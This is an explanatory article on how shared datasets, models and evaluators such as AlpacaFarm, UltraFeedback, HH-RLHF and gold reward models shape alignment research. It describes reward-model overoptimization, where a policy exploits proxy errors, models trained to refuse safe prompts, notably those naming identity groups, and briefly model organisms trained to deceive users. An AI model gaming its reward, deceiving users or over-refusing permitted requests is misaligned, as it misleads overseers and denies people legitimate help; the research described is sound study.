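# Shared Experimental Artifacts and Their Influence on Alignment Research

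## What shared experimental artifacts are and how they can steer research

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Its experiments need material that is slow to make, such as records of which answers people prefer, models to train and probe, and ways to score the results, so researchers often borrow it. A *shared artifact* is a dataset, model, evaluator or code package that was made for one study and that other researchers reuse as experimental material in their own. Examples include AlpacaFarm, a package that simulates human feedback with language models, and Pythia, a family of openly released language models.

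Borrowing saves money and lets one group check another's work on the same material, but many studies can then depend on choices that a single team made for its own purposes. Knowing the training procedure that most of the borrowed parts come from helps show which of those choices matter.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to do little besides continue text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the rest of the process into three stages.

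The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on examples of good responses. The model can then follow instructions reasonably well.

Next comes reward modeling. The fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. A collection of such marked pairs is a *preference dataset*. Developers use it to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into a probability that response A wins:

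$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

In the last stage, developers optimize the language model against those scores. Researchers now call it the *policy*, because they treat it as something that chooses responses. It generates text, the reward model scores the text, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The trouble is that the reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores for very different text can be badly wrong. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy from straying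 too far from its starting point, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting policy}$$

*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, one samples responses from the optimized policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At zero nats, the two policies are identical. At one nat, the optimized policy typically makes its own responses about 2.7 times as likely as the starting policy did. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

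*Best-of-n sampling* optimizes against the reward model without further training. The experimenter draws n responses from an unchanged policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Increasing n strengthens the optimization. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also covers direct-alignment algorithms, which train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model.

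### The parts that researchers reuse

Preference data are an obvious thing to reuse, because good data in large quantities can be expensive and slow to collect, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Research on "offline" RLHF assumes that only a fixed, previously collected dataset is available. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) lists people and large language models as the typical sources of preference labels. A *simulated annotator* is a language model prompted to mark preferences in place of a person. A *language-model judge* evaluates outputs at the end of an experiment, deciding which of two is better or whether one is acceptable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this kind of feedback is easy to scale but may carry the judge model's biases.

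Researchers use gold evaluators to find out when optimization against a reward model starts to do harm. The score from that model, the *proxy reward model*, can't show this because it rises whether or not harm has begun. Asking people at every step would show it, but would be very expensive. Instead, the researcher picks a second reward model, usually larger, as the *gold reward model*, keeps it fixed, and treats its scores as the true preference for the length of the experiment. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the true or gold score stalls or falls. One proposed defense is a *reward-model ensemble*, several proxy models whose scores the researcher combines, often cautiously, so that the policy gains less from any one model's mistakes.

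The other two common kinds are model suites and model organisms. A *model suite* is a set of models of different sizes, trained with a matched procedure and released together. Some suites include *checkpoints*, copies of a model's weights saved at points during training, so that outsiders can study how an ability or a fault develops. In alignment research, a *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a fault, such as a habit of deceiving its user, so that they can study that fault.

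### Flies, oncogenes and chess

The last term comes from biology, where a model organism is a species that many laboratories breed for experiments. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) applied it to benchmark datasets, which machine learning researchers use as a standard way to compare their systems. Like laboratory flies, these datasets are easy to obtain and manipulate. Denton and colleagues argued that this convenience opens gaps between the dataset and the more complicated task it comes to stand in for. They drew on two earlier studies of how biologists came to share their materials.

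Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, described how Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University turned the wild fruit fly into a laboratory instrument. Wild flies carried so many hidden mutations that the first experiments seldom gave the results Mendelian theory predicted, and flies from different places gave different results. This was a serious problem for the group's main project, begun in 1912, which mapped the positions of genes along chromosomes by counting how often traits separated in crosses. Over about a decade, Calvin Bridges did most of the rebuilding of the fly, removing interfering genes and combining chromosomes from various stocks until crosses gave the predicted results. Kohler wrote that "the aims of Mendelian genetics were thus built into the instrument itself."

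Each mapping experiment also turned up new mutants, which needed mapping too, so the supply of problems kept growing. Kohler claims that mapping separated heredity from development and evolution, leaving a narrower question that people could actually answer. Many biologists at the time thought the narrower question was not worth what it left out. The group nonetheless sent its stocks free to qualified researchers who asked, and Kohler credits that exchange with making mapping the standard form of genetics.

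In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura asked why so many American laboratories quickly took up the oncogene theory, which holds that cancer arises when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes. She argued that the theory came in a package with standardized techniques for manipulating DNA. Researchers could use the theory to choose which genes to work on and interpret the results, and the techniques to carry out the experiments. The package gave them what she called "doable" problems, projects that a laboratory could finish with the money, skills and time it had. On her account, researchers chose oncogenes partly for the science and partly because they needed publishable results soon to advance their careers.

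*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) argues that chess played a similar role in early AI but produced fewer results. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess either by searching every line of play to a limited depth or by examining only promising moves, as strong human players do. Shannon preferred the selective approach but worked out only the exhaustive one, using the minimax algorithm, which scores the positions some moves ahead and then works backward on the assumption that each side always picks its best option. Minimax was easy to program and got better with every faster computer. After a minimax program won the first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

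Ensmenger argued that this success drew AI researchers toward deep search and away from other problems and techniques, while producing little theory. The AI pioneer John McCarthy complained in 1997 that it was as if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race. Ensmenger blamed chess itself less than the way minimax and tournament victories had come to define it. If he is right, we can't predict how narrow a research program will become from the artifact alone, because that also depends on the method and the score that people attach to the artifact. The fly itself became useful in a second field, population genetics, once researchers brought new wild varieties into the laboratory.

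### Four ways an artifact can steer research

A shared artifact makes some questions easier to study and leaves the rest as hard as before. Fujimura quotes the chemist Walter Gilbert on a student with no experience of DNA sequencing who used a new standard method to work out about 1,000 bases in seven months. Similarly, a researcher with a public preference dataset can test a new training algorithm while paying only for computing time. But if the dataset does not record who the annotators were, a researcher who wants to know how preferences differ between groups of people still has to recruit annotators.

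Shared artifacts make results easier to compare. When two groups use the same material, a difference in their results probably comes from their methods. Chess gave AI researchers this advantage early on because it already had numerical player ratings, recorded games and tournament rules. They could show measurable progress every year when colleagues in language processing could not. But a quirk in shared material affects everyone's results at once. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which models did well on reading and reasoning tests after training on incomplete inputs, from which a person could do little better than guess. The models had found shortcuts in the datasets. Scores on such a test can be compared across systems but may be a poor measure of reading ability.

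**Visibility.** Some material makes one effect easy to see and others easy to miss. Hermann Muller, a member of Morgan's group, later used flies to study what X-rays do to heredity. The group had long treated each mutant fly as the embodiment of a mutated gene. According to *Technology in scientific practice*, this habit led Muller to look only for changes in individual genes, while scientists working with other organisms approached the question differently. Researchers' habits matter as much as the animal they study. William Castle at Harvard also bred flies, probably enough to produce visible mutants, but according to Kohler he missed them because he was studying fertility and counted only pupae. In alignment, an experiment with a gold reward model shows very clearly where proxy and gold scores diverge, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both models share.

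**Expectation.** Once enough people use an artifact, researchers have to justify leaving it out of a study. In machine learning generally, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" under which the case for a new algorithm depends largely on beating the best existing result on a relevant benchmark. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports critics' complaint that fixed test sets encourage narrow objectives and crowd out more creative work. Fujimura saw the same thing happen in cancer research, where by 1984 scientists were joining the oncogene bandwagon mainly because so many others had. To conclude that reviewers of alignment papers treat any particular dataset or model this way, we would need evidence from reviews, or from authors who say they added an experiment to satisfy a reviewer.

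### What would count as evidence of influence

An artifact has influenced research if, without it or with a different one in its place, researchers would have asked other questions or reached other conclusions. Popularity is easy to measure by counting citations, downloads or the share of papers that use a dataset, but it can differ from influence. Thousands of papers use the same plotting software, which probably didn't shape their findings. A dataset with only a handful of users could have a lot of influence if a widely accepted conclusion depends on it.

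The most direct evidence is the reasons researchers give for their choices. A graduate student told Fujimura about switching from immunology to studying an oncogene after a professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." Alignment researchers sometimes write that a dataset was affordable or that they wanted to compare with earlier work. But people tidy up their reasons afterward, and many papers give none.

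Timing can also suggest that an artifact steered research, if a question was rare before the release and common after it. US National Institutes of Health funding for oncogene projects rose from $5.5 million for 54 projects in 1983 to $103.2 million for 648 in 1987. Some of that growth could be relabeling, because the agency only created the category in 1983. Many of the virologists who switched to oncogenes also had another reason to move, since their previous program had been heavily criticized and had lost support. A surge of alignment papers after a release is similarly hard to attribute to the artifact, because interest in language models was growing anyway. A fairer test would compare the surge with trends in neighboring questions for which nobody released anything.

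One can also examine what researchers could never learn from the artifact. A dataset that records only which of two responses won may not show how strongly the annotator preferred it, a weakness that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes for pairwise comparisons in general. The same book describes RLHF in production as a process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. A researcher with a frozen dataset can study one round of this process but cannot find out what happens when new comparisons come in from the updated policy. Such limits are fairly easy to establish, but it is harder to know whether anyone would have pursued the missing questions.

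The best way to test whether an artifact has shaped a study's conclusions, rather than its questions, is to rerun the study with a different artifact. An *artifact-specific result* is a finding that holds with one artifact but fails or changes when a comparable one replaces it. Comparable artifacts can be hard to make, however. Paullada and colleagues recount an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a widely used collection of labeled photographs, by following its documented procedure and using images from the same period. The new collection still had different statistical properties. Most of the discrepancy came from how the builders combined several annotators' answers into one label, and different thresholds for agreement produced vastly different datasets. So when a finding fails after a swap, either the original artifact or the replacement may be unusual, and it often takes a third artifact to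 determine which.

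## Reused preference data, simulated and human

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with language models and checked whether the same training experiments gave the same results. They wanted researchers to be able to study learning from human feedback without paying annotators every time they tried an idea.

They started with the 52,000 instructions and example responses behind Alpaca, an earlier Stanford model. They set aside 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 for collecting preferences, 20,000 as unlabeled prompts for methods such as reinforcement learning, and 2,000 for tuning, and kept the other 10,000 in reserve. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on the first 10,000, then drew pairs of responses from it for the preference instructions.

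AlpacaFarm uses thirteen simulated annotators to mark the better response in each pair. Each is a prompt for an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use the older Davinci003. The prompts differ in their format, their worked examples and the number of pairs they present at once, and two of the GPT-4 prompts tell the model to prefer long or short answers. AlpacaFarm varies the annotator from pair to pair. It also shuffles the order of the responses, because the models tended to favor whichever came first.

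AlpacaFarm then deliberately flips 25% of the labels at random. The code does this by replacing half the labels with random choices, about half of which match what the annotator would have chosen anyway. This also halves the cost of a thousand simulated comparisons, from about $12 to $6, compared with about $300 for crowdworkers.

The package also includes working code for several training methods, such as best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. To evaluate a trained model, the simulated annotators compare its answers to 805 test instructions with Davinci003's, this time without the flips. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Paying people to make these comparisons cost $242 per model.

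### How closely the simulation matched people

Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%). Neither figure is high, since a coin toss would get 50%. The people were crowdworkers who had agreed with the researchers' own choices on more than 70% of a qualifying test. Dubois and colleagues later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This was reasonable, since random clicking would give the same figure, but it meant that GPT-4's choices had a small influence on which people it was compared with.

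Agreement on single pairs matters less to most users than whether the simulation ranks training methods correctly. Dubois and colleagues tested this by training and evaluating methods once with simulated preferences and once with human ones. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. But that figure includes models they evaluated without training, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B, which differ so much in quality that most judges would order them correctly. Without those models, six systems remain and the correlation is 0.94, the value that results from swapping one neighboring pair.

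That pair was a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples and another fine-tuned on all 52,000. People gave the first a higher win rate (44.3% against 40.7%), while the simulated annotators gave the second a higher one (39.2% against 36.7%). PPO and ChatGPT also changed places in the full ranking. People gave the PPO model a slightly higher win rate (55.1% against 52.9%), but the simulated annotators gave ChatGPT a much higher one (61.4% against 46.8%). The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and both kinds of annotator preferred long ones.

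Dubois and colleagues don't consider either mismatch a major mistake, because they don't expect the larger training set to do much harm or a 7B model to beat ChatGPT by much. They may be right, but they are then doubting the human ratings in a test that uses those ratings as the standard.

The researchers did not evaluate two methods with people because both did badly in simulation, so they would have missed a method that fails only in simulation. The test also covered only models fine-tuned from LLaMA 7B and fairly simple requests with no follow-up questions. A method's best settings might differ between simulated and human labels even when its rank stays the same. For PPO, the researchers used a KL penalty weight of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, partly because the reward scores were on different scales.

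Longer conversations may be harder to simulate. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real people with language models acting as users and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic and more alike, and that their feedback developed differently over several turns. Simulating users is a different task from judging pairs of responses, but the result is a reason not to assume that AlpacaFarm's single-turn validation extends to dialogue.

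### Why the simulator needs bad labels

When the researchers trained on human labels, optimizing harder against the reward model raised the win rate at first, then lowered it through overoptimization. The noisy simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people more often, but its win rates did not decline, and it rated best-of-n sampling with 1,024 responses far above PPO, although people preferred PPO. A researcher who chose the GPT-4 prompt for its higher accuracy would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to optimize for much longer.

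Dubois and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how consistent the labels were. They measured how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Disagreement with the majority | Overoptimization? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No |
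| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

Consistent labels are easy for a reward model to learn. If GPT-4 labels the training pairs and also judges the final answers, a reward model that closely matches GPT-4's preferences leaves the policy few errors to exploit.

Random flips make the copy worse without changing which response the annotators favor overall. If they would choose response A 90% of the time and 25% of the labels are flipped, A wins with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. Each comparison is then weaker evidence, so a reward model trained on the same number of pairs gets more scores wrong by chance. Best-of-n sampling becomes more likely to pick a response that scored well by mistake as it draws more responses.

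Further experiments supported this explanation. With flipped labels, even the single GPT-4 prompt seemed to produce overoptimization, while the 13 annotators without flips did not. The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced the effect. Because they tuned the simulator until overoptimization appeared, independent evidence that human feedback causes it has to come from the experiment with real human labels.

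Random noise is also a crude model of human error, because it is equally likely to affect every pair. People may repeatedly make particular mistakes, such as rewarding a confident but wrong answer. Studying those mistakes would require a different kind of noise.

When people judged the PPO models, the one trained on human labels had a win rate of 55%, the one trained on the single GPT-4 prompt had 50%, and the one trained on the noisy simulation had 43%. The model they all started from had 44%, so the labels that best reproduced the dynamics of human feedback produced no improvement. Dubois and colleagues recommend the noisy annotators for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use.

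Researchers still use AlpacaFarm in 2026, though sometimes with different components. *PORT* (2026) tests a new preference-training method. It flips 30% of the preference labels, uses a model of human preferences as its gold reward model, and starts from LLaMA2-7B and Qwen3-4B. Dubois and colleagues did not validate that combination. Researchers studying overoptimization have also used AlpacaFarm's own 7B reward model as a gold evaluator.

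### UltraFeedback and its errors

UltraFeedback also gets its labels from language models, but its builders had no reason to add noise because they wanted the best training data they could get. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they randomly picked four models from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to the original Alpaca, and collected a response from each.

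GPT-4 then read the four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with reasons for its ratings. In a separate request for each response, it wrote a critique and gave an overall score. This produced about 340,000 comparison pairs, almost three times as many as in the helpful part of Anthropic's human-labeled data.

To compare GPT-4 with people, the researchers had three students judge 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It agreed with the students' majority judgment 68.6% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with AlpacaFarm's 65%, because the students could also declare a tie, which lowers chance agreement to 33%. As a less direct check, the researchers tested a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, which picked the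 response that people had preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four other datasets.

The data soon became standard material for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a direct-alignment algorithm. DPO gives each response the score

$$\beta \log \frac{\text{probability under the policy}}{\text{probability under the starting policy}}$$

and puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. UltraFeedback made variants of DPO cheap to test, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) is a typical example. It trains 8B and 9B models on UltraFeedback-style data, uses a 2024 method called SimPO as a main point of comparison, and reports results on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test.

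Comparability is a stated reason for reusing preference data in at least one paper. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses an UltraFeedback-derived dataset and part of SimPO's setup so that its results compare directly with SimPO and "indirectly with all the other preference optimization methods" in the SimPO experiments. This saves a great deal of computing, but it also makes the new method's ranking depend on the same prompts and models as all the others.

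Some evidence suggests that such rankings can be fragile. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used the Arena-Hard test, with newer judging setups, to re-evaluate the models that SimPO's developers had released. Every preference-trained model scored below the supervised baseline, unlike on the AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench tests. The paper then kept those two tests as its main evaluations. The test changed while the training data stayed the same, so the problem could be in the test or the data.

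The best training settings can depend on the preference dataset. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tested the same nine combinations of learning rate and β on UltraFeedback and on Dolci, a newer preference dataset, with five sizes of the Qwen3 model. The same combination was best on both datasets at the smallest size, but not consistently at larger ones. On UltraFeedback, the best combination always used the highest learning rate tested, so the true optimum may be higher still. A researcher who copies settings from an UltraFeedback paper to other data could easily attribute poor results to the method when the learning rate was at fault.

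While preparing to train its model Notus-7B, the data-annotation company Argilla sorted the examples by score and found that some responses with the highest possible overall score, 10, had harshly negative critiques. It eventually narrowed the scoring errors down to about 2,000 examples. Hugging Face had used these overall scores to choose the preferred response in each pair when training Zephyr-7B, an influential open model.

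Argilla switched to the average of the four separate ratings, which changed the preferred response in roughly half the cases. The dataset has nearly 64,000 prompts, so 2,000 bad scores can't explain that many changes. Most must come from choosing one kind of GPT-4 rating over the other, even where both are free of errors.

Notus, which Argilla released on December 1, 2023, differs from Zephyr only in its preference data, so comparing them shows how much changing that data affected the finished model. Notus won 91.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%, while Zephyr led on MT-Bench by 7.34 to 7.30. Replacing half the preferred responses barely changed either score. The two kinds of rating may disagree mostly about responses of similar quality, or the tests may be too coarse to show the difference.

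Cui and colleagues included every question from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, in their dataset and said so in their paper. They searched for overlap with only three other test sets, removed 48 matches, and advised users to check the data against their own evaluations. Argilla didn't know about the TruthfulQA overlap when it trained Notus on the data. After researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed it out, Argilla warned that the TruthfulQA scores of Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. Documenting the overlap didn't protect people who used the data without reading the details.

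It is less clear whether the labels also carry a bias in values. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the published preference about 73% and 75% of the time, but a scorer trained to detect unsafe content agreed only 45% of the time. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels favor helpfulness over safety. The evidence is fairly weak, since 45% is close to chance and many pairs may contain little for a safety scorer to judge, because Cui and colleagues had not deliberately added safety conversations.

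Some researchers in 2026 use only UltraFeedback's prompts. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) takes 10,000 of them, generates new responses with Mistral 7B and scores them with Qwen3-8B. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) also uses new responses, labeled by a recent reward model. GPT-4's scoring errors can't affect studies like these, but the TruthfulQA questions among the prompts can unless researchers remove them.

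### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

The best-known human-labeled alternative is Anthropic's 2022 dataset, usually called HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and compared pairs of its responses. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get more varied conversations.

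Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the result in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, reading 4,200 of the preferred responses in the harmless part. Only 11.8% were what one would hope for, such as a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been preferred because the alternative was worse. The auditors labeled the responses themselves and read each conversation only once, so the exact shares are uncertain.

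How much this matters depends on how a researcher uses the pairs. A reward model can still learn from two bad responses which one is worse. Treating the preferred response as an example to imitate is much riskier. A common DPO recipe does this by fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses before preference training.

Chehbouni and colleagues used this recipe on three small models with no extensive safety training. GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing after training on the helpful part alone. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones. Among the safe prompts, it refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and only 20% of those that used the word "older". Some identity terms, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the harmless part of the data, where the conversations are hostile. The auditors suspected that models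 learn to associate such terms with harm.

They tested this by removing every training conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% in GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% in OPT, but hardly changed in Pythia. So the association explains at most part of the problem. The refusal counts are a little doubtful, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in replies about not understanding the question. Some of the apparent gain in safety is probably confusion that the models learned from the failed responses.

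The audit also looked at 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the data as a benchmark for preference optimization or cited the work as background. About half described a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a consequence of making models safe. Anthropic had mentioned the trade-off as a possible limitation of its dataset. If the auditors are right, researchers have generalized a property of one dataset to AI as a whole. However, the audit didn't show that better data would remove the trade-off, and some of it would surely remain, because a few requests are for help with doing harm.

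Despite this, the dataset is still widely used. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, report more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026 and over 500 public reward models trained on it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it "a standard benchmark for alignment research".

HH-RLHF refers to different data in different papers, though. That paper drops long examples and keeps about 71,000 training pairs, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses a cleaned copy with about 112,000, and *Ultra-DPO* (2026), which also trains on UltraFeedback, describes a set of 170,000. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which presents an open model, uses only the prompts, with a newer reward model for scoring. It reports that the unfiltered prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially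 coding.

Tanwar and Atanasova chose HH-RLHF because it was widely used and already divided into helpful and harmless parts. They trained 54 reward models on one part or both, and the models trained on both often did worse than those trained on only one. Inside the models, the two goals relied partly on the same neurons, and the researchers concluded that the goals compete for those neurons.

The audit suggests another possible explanation. The two parts of HH-RLHF cover very different topics, and a confused non-answer can win a comparison in the harmless part that it would lose in the helpful one. A reward model trained on both therefore gets conflicting training signals about what makes a response good, whether or not helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in general. Repeating the experiment with another dataset that covers both goals would help distinguish the two explanations.

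## Gold reward models as a stand-in for human judgement

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model to measure the effect described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Researchers had often seen this happen to reward models but had not measured it carefully because human labels were expensive.

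### How the experiment works

1. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with six billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for its instruction-following model InstructGPT, and froze it as the gold model.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and held back 10% for testing.
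3. They trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, with either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score as they went.

The gold model supplies the labels and scores the results, so any gap between the proxy and gold scores counts as the proxy's error. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture.

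The gold model's labels contain no noise. Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were harder to interpret. Overoptimization appeared even with the noise-free labels, though it did not with AlpacaFarm's cleaner labels, perhaps because most of Gao and colleagues' proxy models were too small to copy the gold model well.

### Two laws and their peaks

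The laws relate the gold score R to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated the divergence directly from n:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Later work, including Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, treats this formula as an upper bound. The fitted laws are

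$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The logarithms are natural, and a and b differ for each method and proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is its location.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d. The peak is at

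$$d = e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

and its height is b times that value of d.

For example, with invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,407 (peak) | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

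The first 100 samples bring 94% of the possible gain. Going from the peak to 60,000 samples loses only 7% of that gain, and the score would return to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced. With the also invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, its curve peaks at about d = 4.5, or 20 nats.

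### How far the results can be trusted

Gao and colleagues arrived at the best-of-n law using runs with at most 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the law accurately predicted the new gold scores. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to the original data, because they could not have chosen the formula to suit data they had not yet collected.

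The reinforcement learning law has weaker support. It extrapolated well from low to high divergence, but Gao and colleagues had chosen it after seeing the full curves. It also can't be right near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite. A version with a finite slope extrapolated much worse, and power laws needed an extra coefficient and were still close to the logarithm. Neither law explains the proxy scores, which they could not fit satisfactorily.

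"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" offers a partial explanation of the gold curves. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise were normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average. Optimization would be inefficient, but the gold score would never fall. The paper attributes the decline mostly to responses that differ too much from those the proxy learned from.

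Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the policy could gain more before the gold score began to fall. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The 6B policy started with better responses than the 1.2B one and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

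A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence and acted like stopping training early, though this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Reinforcement learning also produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so equal divergence under the two methods does not mean equal optimization against the reward model.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and larger ones did not need many fewer comparisons to pass that point. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the researchers suggested that it could be an artifact of their setup. They had seen similar curves in one other environment, WebGPT, but warned that the method might transfer poorly to human feedback because reward models' errors may be correlated.

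A gold model also makes it practical to study repeated rounds of RLHF, because it can label each round's new responses. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit of splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, splitting raises the final gold score by b × d × log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran such rounds.

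### The same curve with GPT-4 as the gold standard

The method spread widely. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) calls it "widely accepted" and says it was used because human analysis was unaffordable.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to methods that have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven settings of β, which controls how far the policy can move. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with the ones in the dataset, and the models' win rates replaced the gold score.

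The win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. Runs that allowed a lot of divergence often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with another model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The experiment therefore supports the finding that win rates rise and then fall, but it doesn't show which law fits better. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which makes similar curves hard to distinguish. Neither law can hold indefinitely for win rates, because both eventually fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

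Policy size mattered this time, with the 1B model overoptimizing almost immediately and the 6.9B model less prone to it. This result need not contradict Gao and colleagues, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy reward model.

People had chosen the preferred summaries in the training data, but GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the fall in win rate could come from differences between those people's preferences and GPT-4's judgements. This could not happen in the original design, where the same gold reward model labelled the training data and scored the results.

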